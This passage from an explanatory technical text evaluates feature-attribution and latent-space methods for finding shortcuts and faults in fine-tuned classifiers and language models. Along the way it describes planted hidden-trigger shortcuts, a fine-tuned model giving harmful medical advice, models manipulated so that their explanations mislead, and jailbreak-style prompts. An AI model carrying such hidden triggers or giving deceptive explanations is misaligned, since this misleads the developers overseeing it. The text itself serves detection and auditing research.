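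Some methods that found a single planted word were less precise when there were two. LIME's precision on BERT fell from 0.98 for one word to 0.77 for two, and that of gradient times input on the LSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.76. A precision near 0.5 can mean that a method finds one of the two words but ranks the other far down. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, gradient norm had a precision of 0.56 for the ordered pair in the LSTM, and a developer would have had to read an average of 13 words down the ranking to see both. Only gradient norm on BERT did well on all three types of fault, although its precision fell to 0.87 for the word in context on film reviews ten times as long.

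Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in the gradient, instead of taking its length, cut precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. Explaining the probability instead of the logit cut the precision of integrated gradients with the mask baseline from 0.71 to 0.48. Increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. A developer who picks integrated gradients from a software library without testing the settings could therefore get a good tool or a nearly useless one.

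Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The planted words were also unusually easy targets because they had no other meaning and predicted the label perfectly.

### Tests on language models

Later tests on language models that generate text show that the 2021 rankings for the older BERT and LSTM models do not carry over directly. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut in GPT-2. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training examples. When they put the "negative" actor into positive reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. With names in 1% of the examples, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. Even a name that appeared in only 0.1% of the examples and matched the label 80% of the time lowered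 accuracy on such reviews by 4%.

Eshuijs and colleagues then made two versions of each of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the "negative" actor and one with a random name, and compared the scores that an attribution method assigned to the names. This is a stricter test than checking whether the planted word comes first, because a method that highlights every name would fail it. LIME separated the planted name from random names better than integrated gradients did. A new method, head-based token attribution, separated them by a wider margin than LIME and needed one run of the model instead of 3,000. It finds the attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) that push the output towards one label, and traces their contribution back to the words. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test gradient norm, which did best on BERT. They also warn that their method can highlight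 the full stop at the end of a sentence if the model has gathered the sentence's meaning there.

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten or more examples of a rule, but only one example settled which rule was meant. For instance, "aa → aaaa" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters", but "vvv → vvvvv" fits only the first rule. The researchers fine-tuned the models on each task, kept the prompts that a model answered correctly, and checked whether each attribution method ranked the decisive example near the top.

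Gradient norm usually did best among the gradient methods, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, so a good result on a small model may not hold for a bigger one. Asking the model which example had been most informative worked better on larger models but worse as the number of examples grew. Every method did poorly on three of the tasks, which involved ordinary sentence features such as verb tense.

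Deleting each example in turn and measuring the effect worked best overall. But on four of the five tasks with competing rules, this method ranked the decisive example in the top two only 52% to 59% of the time for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The researchers found a likely reason: without the decisive example, the model fell back on a rule it preferred anyway. On one task, with that example removed, it answered 98% of the prompts correctly when its preferred rule was right and 0.5% when the other rule was. When the preferred rule was right, the example made little difference to the answer, so a low score for it was arguably correct. The benchmark was based on the assumption that the model needed the decisive example, but often it did not. The accuracy check in the planted-shortcut protocol is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

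A simpler test gave a better result. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned language models on tasks in which a single word decides the label, and all the models reached 100% accuracy. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, gave high values only to the decisive word. The explanations were also fairly stable across models trained with different random choices. A single decisive word is the easiest case, though, and the BERT and LSTM results show that success on it is little evidence that the method will work on harder ones.

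Researchers can also apply attribution to a model's internal features instead of its input words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features of a language model, then changed the features directly and measured the effect on the output. The rank correlation between the size of an attribution and the size of the measured effect was about 0.26 for a linear classifier built on the features and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the linear classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients did not predict the direction of the effects, but the classifier's weights did, with a correlation of 0.41.

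All these tests check for a shortcut that is present in the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes errors that occur when the shortcut is absent. The researchers fine-tuned an image network to distinguish sheep from cows, using training data in which an artificial patch marked the sheep. The network then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. An attribution map of such a picture could not show the cause, because there was no patch to highlight. A comment classifier could have the same fault if it let insults pass because they mentioned no group. To find this fault, the developers would have to examine the training examples or add the missing feature to the comment.

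### Scrambling the model

An easier test needs no planted fault. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained parameters of image networks with random ones and recomputed the attributions. Randomizing the parameters destroys everything the network has learned, so an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what it learned. They randomized one layer after another, from the output to the input, and also tried each layer separately.

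Plain gradients changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, produced nearly the same picture however much of the network was random. Its pictures looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, which uses no model, produced similar ones.

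A person could still make out a bird in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attribution stayed similar. But when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the output, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so some of the input's shape survives in the map whatever the network does. A developer who compared the maps by eye would have missed the change.

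In a second version, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it memorised more than 95% of them. This network had learned no real connection between images and labels, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as a sensible explanation would.

Later work found problems with the test. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the result depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that scrambling only the upper layers leaves much of the activity in the lower ones intact, so a good explanation should still partly resemble the original. Noisy explanations can pass because noise differs from one run to the next.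 Failing the test can therefore give developers a strong reason to distrust a method, but a method that passes may still miss a shortcut.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, to trained and randomised language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature appeared. The scores for trained and randomised models were far closer to each other than to those of a control. A high score is therefore no evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

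### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Planted faults and scrambled weights test a method on particular models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a method can guarantee for all models of a given kind. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

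The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by up to δ from its present value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of ±δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, whatever the behaviour within that range. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

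An example with one feature shows the problem. Let x be the share of a comment written in capital letters, and suppose that a comment has x = 0.6 and the baseline is x = 0. Three imaginary classifiers all give the baseline a score of 0 and the comment a score of 3:

- The first rises to 3 at x = 0.3 and then stays flat.
- The second rises steadily, with the score 5x.
- The third rises to 4 at x = 0.4 and then falls, reaching 3 at x = 0.6.

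Completeness requires the attribution to be 3 in every case, but adding a few capital letters would leave the first score unchanged, raise the second and lower the third. The attribution describes the whole distance from the baseline to the comment, while the user asked about small changes to the comment. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

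It follows that no rule for reading the attribution can reliably tell two local behaviours apart. Let sensitivity be the rate at which a rule detects models that respond to the feature, and specificity the rate at which it clears models that do not, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that detects 90% of the planted faults can clear at most 10% of the fault-free cases, which is no better than raising the alarm at random 90% of the time.

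The researchers also tested trained networks, because real networks might behave better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time to measure its true effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients did much better in some tests on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

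The theorem does not imply that the attributions are miscalculated, and the 3 in the example is the correct difference from the baseline. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change, or to linear models, where all the methods recover the true effects. It also does not directly cover a feature with only two values, such as a word that is present or absent, although the classifiers 4a + 5b and b + 8ab in the previous section showed a similar ambiguity. Because the theorem concerns all possible models, a method could still work well on a particular kind of model, but this has to be measured with tests such as the planted-shortcut tests.

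Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to define the question exactly and then run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect a change in output of at least ε when the feature increases by up to δ. Trying n random values in this range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a model that responds with a probability of at least

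1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough to detect 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, the researchers calculate that detecting over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

The developers of the comment classifier can test whether a group name changes the verdict on a harmless comment by running the comment with the name and without it. This takes only two runs, but knowing which words to try is harder. Ravuru and Srivastava automate both the choice of patterns and the testing. One language model proposes patterns in the training data as short programs that detect them, another rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and a third checks the rewriting. The change in the classifier's probability then shows whether it used the pattern.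 They found with this method that BERT relied on patterns that RoBERTa did not use.

Retraining also limits what a feature ranking can show. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same across retraining and put every feature in order. If "Muslim" and "mosque" usually occur together, one training run may produce a classifier that relies more on the first, and another run one that relies more on the second. To reflect both classifiers, a ranking must either change between runs or leave the two words tied. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Averaging over at least 25 trained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but the average doesn't describe the one model the developers intend to release.

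### Choosing and calibrating a method

A planted fault shows how well a method finds faults of the same type, but natural faults may be harder to find. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied three tools that read a language model's activations and had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier tests. They gave an AI agent a conversation in which a model had behaved unexpectedly without being trained to, and asked whether a certain change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than they were when it read only the conversation. This result is a reason to make planted faults as natural as possible, although the tools are not attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey add that someone can deliberately manipulate a model so that its explanations mislead while its outputs barely change.

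The developers of the comment classifier could proceed as follows:

1. State the question as a change to the input and an effect on the output. If the suspected words are known, make the change and measure the effect directly. Use attribution to look for words that nobody has thought of.
2. Plant faults that resemble the suspected ones. Start from the same reference model and use the same training procedure, but make an ordinary word, such as the name of a town, go with abusive comments. Include a two-word shortcut and one that holds only 80% of the time. Train a matching model without the fault, and repeat both with several random seeds.
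3. Check that the first model uses the shortcut. Remove the planted word from each test comment and keep the comments whose score changes. For comparison, use comments that contain the same word in the model without the fault.
4. Run several methods with several settings on both models. Suppose one of them ranks the town first in 180 of 200 comments for the model with the fault, and in 10 of 200 for the model without it. It then finds 90% of the cases, with false alarms in 5%.
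5. Repeat the attributions with scrambled parameters, comparing signed values and not just pictures. Drop any method whose results hardly change.
6. Choose the method and settings with the best balance of detections and false alarms across all the planted faults, and test that choice on a new planted fault. Write down the settings, including the baseline, the target score and the number of variants, before looking at the real model, so that nobody can pick the explanation they prefer afterwards.

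## Scoring explanations over many inputs and across checkpoints

After choosing an attribution method and its settings, the developers of the comment classifier must decide how many comments to explain and how to judge the model from the results. Many people read a few explanations and generalise from them. Zhou and colleagues tested how well this works for a sentiment classifier. They derived rules about strongly positive words and about stop words such as "the" from 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences from film reviews, then checked the rules on 1,910 other sentences.

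Rules based on a single sentence depended heavily on the sentence chosen and often failed on others. With 10 sentences, only one rule, about stop words, held for more than 80% of the words it covered. Rules did badly when they were based on beliefs about how a sentiment classifier should work, such as that more positive words get higher attributions. Writing a separate rule for every word in 30 sentences worked best, but this produced more than 500 rules, and similar words often had very different ones.

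An explanation can also look sound because the input does not contain the shortcut (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.) For example, the comment "You are an idiot" mentions no group, so its attributions cannot show how the classifier treats group names.

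### How many inputs to explain

A random sample supports a definite statement even if it contains no fault. Suppose a fault affects a share p of all comments. The chance that n random comments include none of the affected ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, the developers can rule out a fault this common with 95% confidence. The largest p they cannot rule out solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

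because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10 clean explanations, the fault could still affect 26% of comments. After 30 it could affect almost 10%, and after 300 about 1%.

This assumes that the method reveals the fault whenever it is present. If the method detects only a share s of the affected comments, the bound becomes 3/(ns). With 300 comments, the bound is 1.1% for a method that found 90% of the planted faults. It would be 3.4% for integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which found only 29% of single planted words on BERT. The true s may be lower for natural faults than for planted ones.

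A method that raises a false alarm on 5% of sound cases will flag about 15 of 300 comments even if the classifier has no fault. The developers have to check each one, for instance by removing the suspected word and running the classifier again, before they can call the sample clean.

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If one comment in 100,000 contains the trigger for a hidden behaviour, a random sample of 300 comments will almost certainly not include such a comment.

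### Scoring attributions against human judgement

Reading 300 explanations takes time, and two readers may judge them differently. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, replace the reader with a score. For each input, people mark the region that should matter, H. The attribution method supplies the region S whose attributions exceed a threshold. The overlap of the two is

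IoU = |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|

which is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Another measure checks only whether the feature with the highest attribution lies inside H. Explanation alignment is the average of either measure over a whole dataset.

In the comment "My Muslim neighbour thinks you are an idiot", a moderator might mark only "idiot". If the attributions for both "Muslim" and "idiot" exceed the threshold, the overlap is 1/2. The other measure gives 1 if "idiot" has the highest attribution and 0 if "Muslim" does.

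Bang and colleagues tested the scores on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They put a small coloured square in the corner of every picture. In one version of the data, the colour matched the digit, so every 0 had a red square and every 1 an orange one. In the other version, the colours were random. They trained a network on each version, then computed both networks' plain gradients on pictures where the colour matched the digit.

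They also fine-tuned an image network, ResNet50, to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. In the faulty model's training data, nearly all the smiling people had black hair and nearly all the others had blond hair. The sound model saw balanced data. The marked region was the mouth, and the attributions came from Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from a late layer of the network. The results were as follows:

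| Model | Accuracy with shortcut in the test data | Accuracy without it | Top feature in marked region | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, sound | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.294 |
| Digits, faulty | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.087 |
| Smiles, sound | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% | 0.175 |
| Smiles, faulty | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0% | 0.005 |

In both tests, the faulty model was more accurate on data that contained the shortcut, but alignment revealed the fault without anyone having to guess the shortcut. When Bang and colleagues marked the coloured square instead of the digit, the faulty model's top feature fell inside the square in 93.7% of pictures, and the sound model's in none.

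However, the sound models' scores are far from 100%. The sound digit network's top pixel was off the digit in about 30% of pictures and never in the square, so in those pictures it must have been on the black background. That can be reasonable, because filling in a blank pixel may turn one digit into another. But a developer with only one model and a score of 26.3% would not know whether to worry. The score becomes informative when compared with that of a similar model, such as a matching model with a planted fault.

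### When the score misleads

Bang and colleagues trained three more smile classifiers on balanced data, all with 92% or 93% accuracy. The top feature was on the mouth in 84.0% of pictures for one model, 39.0% for another and 0.2% for the third, which mostly used the nose. Judged by the mouth alone, the third model looks as bad as the model that relied on hair, although its top feature was almost never on the hair. A smile changes the whole face, so the marked region was too narrow. A low score therefore means that the model's top feature is often outside the region people marked, and sometimes people should revise that region.

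A region can also be too wide. All three models had their top feature on the skin in more than 99% of pictures, which is expected because skin covers most of the face. The same problem arises with text if moderators mark whole sentences instead of words.

In a larger study, Bang and colleagues scored 195 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using a box around the object as the marked region. Overlap scores depended on the attribution method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers, which process a picture in square patches, scored lower than convolutional networks, at least partly because plain gradients produced blocky maps for them. Scores are therefore not comparable across attribution methods or types of network. The choice between overlap and top feature mattered less, since the two ranked the models similarly,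 with a correlation of 0.90.

Some models had high accuracy but low alignment, or the reverse. Alignment also did not predict how well a model could learn a new set of pictures from one example per class. A high alignment score does not rule out a shortcut inside the marked region. For example, a model that recognises apples only by their red colour would still have its top feature on the apple. If moderators mark "Muslim idiot" as the insult, the score does not show which of the two words the classifier used.

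### What an average hides

Suppose the top word is one that moderators marked in 95% of most comments, but in only 20% of comments about Muslims, which make up 2% of the total. The average is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 20% = 93.5%

which is only 1.5 points below the score of a classifier without the fault.

In an example from Delzer and Bender, a real network had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and in 98% of its training pictures the brightness of the background also indicated the correct answer. The network was right on 97.5% of 200 validation pictures, but wrong on all four in which the background indicated the wrong answer. On a test set with equal numbers of every combination of square and background brightness, its accuracy was 51.1%. Splitting the training data into groups would not have revealed the problem, because the network had memorised the 16 exceptions there and scored 100%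 in every group.

The developers should therefore compute every score separately for each group that matters, using enough comments about each group that the model did not see in training. If 1% of comments mention Muslims, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Even if the explanations for those three show no fault, a fault could still affect up to 63% of such comments. To get the 1% bound for a group, the developers need to explain 300 comments about that group.

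Checking many groups makes it more likely that at least one of the bounds is wrong. For eight groups, the developers can lower the permitted chance of error for each bound from 5% to 5%/8. The bound then becomes about 5.1/n, or 1.7% for 300 comments per group.

### Rules with measured reliability

Marking the relevant words in thousands of comments takes a lot of work. The *EXSUM* rules from the first section avoid this because they select words by properties such as their part of speech or how positive they are. Zhou and colleagues measure each rule's coverage, validity and sharpness. Sharpness is one minus the probability that a random word's attribution falls in the rule's range.

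A rule's sharpness falls as its range widens. Widening the range of the "memorable" rule until it held for 90% of the words lowered its sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%.

Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules for the whole sentiment classifier, covering, for example, negations, names of people and strongly negative adjectives. When several rules apply to a word, the highest one on the list is used. They adjusted the ranges on 300 sentences and tested the rules on the other 1,910. The rules covered every word and held for 89.4% of them. Their sharpness was only 26.2%, so an attribution drawn at random would have satisfied them about 74% of the time. The work took three hours and produced a rough description of the model at best.

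Unexpectedly, the attributions of stop words leaned positive, with an average range of −0.07 to 0.12. The attribution method, SHAP, masks words out, and the classifier rated sentences more negatively when this made them ungrammatical.

For the comment classifier, one rule might be that group names in harmless comments have attributions between −0.03 and 0.03. If the rule holds in 92% of cases, the developers should look at the other 8%. If most of those involve one group, they have found a subgroup for which the rule fails, which they couldn't have seen from the overall validity.

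### Clustering explanations

Scores by group require someone to name the groups. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, look for groups in the explanations themselves. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every picture of a class. They use layer-wise relevance propagation.
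2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. For maps hᵢ and hⱼ, a common measure of similarity is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
4. Calculate how readily the resulting network of links falls apart into separate clusters. The calculation produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues. Several values near zero followed by a jump indicate that many well-separated clusters.
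5. Look at examples from each cluster and decide whether its grounds are legitimate.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. They found four clusters for horses. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, and on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding in another. In the remaining two, it relied on a source tag at the edge of the picture, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide ones in the other. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing. Cutting out the tag sharply lowered the score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

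They also examined a neural network they had fine-tuned on the same photographs. It ignored the tag, but the clusters for aeroplanes showed that it relied partly on the padding added to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes usually continued a plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already looked through attribution maps for all 20 classes and missed this. A later extension, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), ranks classes by how cleanly their clusters separate, so people can start with the most suspicious ones.

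Clustering works less well when the shortcut is subtle or the exceptions are rare. Delzer and Bender tried it on nine versions of five image datasets, and eight of those versions had at most 16 exceptions among 800 training pictures. They found no usable clusters for four versions. Clustering failed on both versions of a task in which hair colour correlated with gender, which a network can recognise only by combining many features. Some successes took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have repeated them.

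Text needs an extra step because a word can appear anywhere in a comment. The developers could add up the attributions for each word in a fixed vocabulary, or for categories such as insults and group names, and then cluster those totals.

### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

All these scores describe one model, so developers who want to know what an update did have to compute them for the reference model too. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that explanations should address the change itself. Suppose a fine-tuned medical assistant discourages urgent care, and its attributions are high for "mild" and "wait". Those attributions may have been just as high before fine-tuning, when the advice was good. They can help explain the change in behaviour only if they changed with it.

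The small classifier from the second section illustrates the calculation. Suppose the reference model has the score 4a + b and the updated model 2a + 3b + 4ab, where a stands for an insult and b for a group name. For a comment with both, integrated gradients give:

| | Insult | Group name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Updated model | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Difference | 0 | +4 | +4 |

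The updated model's attributions alone suggest that it uses both words. Comparing them with the attributions from before the update shows that the update raised the score entirely through the group name. Both models must have the same input, baseline and target score, or the difference may come from the measurement.

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that behavioural tests are not enough, because they show what changed but give little help in predicting the next change or choosing a remedy. Comparing the updated model with the reference model can also miss a fault. If the reference model already relied on group names and the update left this alone, the difference is zero even though the fault remains. The developers need the comparison to check claims about what must stay the same, and the updated model's own scores to check claims about what it should do.

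*Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations* (Agarwal, 2023) compared an aggregate score before and after fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP had to recognise people's professions in photographs with a black mask over the face. The highest attribution fell on the masked face in 12.5% of pictures of women and 21.17% of pictures of men before fine-tuning, and in 20.45% and 29.41% afterwards. This could mean that fine-tuning made the model rely more on where the face was.

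The evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with 88 pictures of women and 85 of men, so the increase would be seven pictures in each group. Agarwal also explained the similarity to a caption before fine-tuning but a class probability afterwards, and the second section showed that the choice of target can change attributions a great deal.

Developers who save checkpoints during training can also see when a change began. Lapuschkin and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of a network as it learned the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They computed attributions for the same game frames at every checkpoint and measured

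r = (attribution on the object / attribution on the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

The second factor stops large objects from scoring highly just because they are large. Over six training runs, attribution rose first for the ball, then for the paddle, and after about 40 to 50 of the 200 stages, for the tunnels that a good player digs through the wall. The developers of the comment classifier could plot the same quantity for group names, using word counts instead of areas, to see when it began to rise during fine-tuning.

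### The medical-advice experiment

Ciaperoni and colleagues tried out their approach on the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5, a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts had made it give harmful medical advice, such as playing down symptoms. They compared it with the reference model on 15 prompts, in four steps:

1. They used integrated gradients to explain the log-likelihood of the reference model's answer in both models. In the one prompt they show, "mild" and "headache" had higher attributions after fine-tuning.
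2. They compared the two models' activations layer by layer with CKA, an index of how similarly two sets of activations are arranged. The early layers had hardly changed. The last three had, and the third-to-last differed most.
3. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer with the reference model's while it wrote its answers, a technique called activation patching. The answers became more similar to the reference model's.
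4. They trained a probe to tell the two models' answers apart from the activations at that layer, using 400 prompts that another language model had generated from the original 15. It was right more than 95% of the time. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the activations as the fine-tuned model wrote, which is known as steering. In the one example they show, clearly unsafe advice became more reasonable.

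The steps fit together, but each is weaker evidence than it may seem. The attribution result comes from a single prompt and from a method that did poorly in several of the planted-fault tests. The attributions were also computed for the reference model's safer answer. Taken at face value, a higher attribution for "mild" means that the word did more to make that answer likely, which does not explain why the fine-tuned model wrote a harmful one. Computing attributions for the harmful answer in both models would have been more relevant.

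The patching result is weaker than it looks because the patch was applied so late in the model. Activations at the third-to-last layer reflect all 22 layers up to that point, so replacing them with the reference model's brings in most of that model's computation. The answers would probably become more similar wherever in those layers the harmful change had occurred. Patching other layers as well would have helped to locate the change. The measure was also similarity of meaning rather than harm, and an answer can closely resemble the reference model's but leave out the advice to call a doctor.

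The probe learned to separate the two models' answers, which may differ in length and style as well as in safety, so its direction may not represent harmful advice. One improved answer is also not enough to show how often steering works.

The experiment also lacks a control that Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend for separating the change of interest from the general effects of training. They could have fine-tuned the same model on a similar amount of sound medical advice. If the last three layers had changed just as much, that finding would have had nothing to do with harm. They also mention, but did not run, a test that puts the fine-tuned model's activations into the reference model to see whether the reference model's advice gets worse.

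Fifteen prompts is a small sample. Even if a result had held for all of them, and the prompts had been chosen at random, it could still fail for about 18% of similar prompts. The experiment demonstrates a workable sequence of steps but does not establish what made this model's advice harmful.

### How much fine-tuning contributed to one response

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how large a part fine-tuning played in a model's processing of a particular prompt. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of activations. Let x be the fine-tuned model's activations on reaching a layer, f(x) what that layer adds, and r(x) what the reference model's layer would add to the same x. The layer's output then splits exactly into two parts:

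f(x) = r(x) + [f(x) − r(x)]

The part in square brackets comes from fine-tuning. It differs from the activation difference, for which each model processes the prompt separately from start to finish. Nuti and colleagues add up each part over all layers at the prompt's last token. If R is the total for the reference part and F the total for the fine-tuning part, the tuning contribution is

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖R‖ + ‖F‖)

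where ‖ ‖ adds up the sizes of the numbers in a list, ignoring their signs. If R is (3, −1) and F is (1, 0), the tuning contribution is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. The calculation requires access to both models and about one extra forward pass.

Nuti and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning part affects behaviour by making it larger or smaller in every layer. Increasing it by 25% made a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 agree 24% more with statements of Christian belief. They also compared web page excerpts, which resemble the original training data, with chat prompts, which resemble fine-tuning data. For eight of nine models, a random chat prompt had a higher tuning contribution than a random web excerpt at least 89% of the time, and for the ninth, 63% of the time. The tuning contribution also tended to fall when a prompt was designed to get around a model's safety training.

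Comparing only the two models' final activations can give a different result from measuring the tuning contribution. When Nuti and colleagues gave a model prompts with more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question, the difference between the final activations at first shrank, while the tuning contribution grew.

Fine-tuning can contribute as much to a good answer as to a bad one, so a high value does not mean that it did something wrong. The measure can also miss changes, because contributions from different layers cancel if they point in opposite directions. It may still help developers choose which responses to explain. For a car-maintenance assistant, they could rank questions about friendship by their tuning contribution and start with the highest, since fine-tuning was not meant to affect those answers. They should rank only similar kinds of text together, because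 chat prompts score higher than web text regardless of what the assistant learned about cars.

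## Examining how inputs are distributed in latent space

The developers run a few thousand comments through the classifier and record each comment's activations at one layer as a point in latent space. The points can show whether abusive and harmless comments are separated, whether comments group by something that should not matter, such as religion, and whether new comments fall outside the region the fine-tuning data occupied. Recording the reference model's activations for the same comments also shows how fine-tuning moved the points.

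### Choosing layers and inputs

A language model computes activations for every token, so the developers first have to reduce each comment to one point. They can average over all its tokens or use a single token, such as the one from which the classifier computes its verdict. Averaging can hide the effect of one word in a long comment. They have to use the same method for both models.

The results also depend on which layer the developers examine. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied each model's final output step to the activations at every layer, to see what answer the model would give if it stopped there. In four language models and three kinds of task, the early layers gave worse answers than the later ones. This test may understate what early layers contain, because the output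 step is built for the last layer. In the last layer, however, two comments can lie close together simply because they get the same verdict, even if for different reasons. The developers should therefore look at several layers, including some in the middle.

If most comments about Muslims in a random sample are abusive, a cluster of abusive comments would look much like a cluster of comments about Muslims. It is better to collect equal numbers of comments that contain only an insult, only a group name, both, or neither.

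### Plots and distances between groups

People can't view 768 dimensions directly, so they usually start with a two-dimensional plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the points along the two perpendicular directions in which they vary most. It leaves out the other directions, which may include the shortcut. Suppose the comments' topic produces a variance of 9 in one direction and their length a variance of 4 in another. In a third direction, every comment with a group name lies at +1 and every comment without one at −1, a variance of 1. The plot would show only topic and length, even though the third direction perfectly separates comments with a group name from those without.

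Other methods, such as UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. They often produce clear clusters, but the size of a cluster and its distance from the others mean little, and both can change with the settings. Developers can use a plot to form hypotheses, which they should then check by measuring distances in the full latent space.

The simplest measurement compares the centres of groups. Let h be the average point of harmless comments without a group name, a the average of abusive comments, and m the average of harmless comments about Muslims. The position of m on the line from h to a is

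t = (m − h) · (a − h) / ‖a − h‖²

which is 0 at the harmless centre and 1 at the abusive one. With h = (0, 0), a = (10, 0) and m = (6, 2), t is 0.6. If t was 0.1 in the reference model, fine-tuning has moved harmless comments about Muslims half of the way towards the abusive ones. This ratio is easier to compare between checkpoints than a plain distance, because fine-tuning tends to push classes apart and so lengthens many distances at once. But an average of 0.6 could also mean that half of the comments lie at 0.2 and half at 1, so the developers should calculate t for single comments as well.

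### Mahalanobis distance

To decide whether a new comment is unusual, the developers need to know how far ordinary comments spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the centre of the cloud, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Suppose a cloud is centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis, 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between them. The point (3, 0) is at a distance of √(9/4) = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) is at a distance of √(2.25/0.25) = 3. The second point is nearer to the centre in the ordinary sense but more unusual, because the cloud is narrower in that direction.

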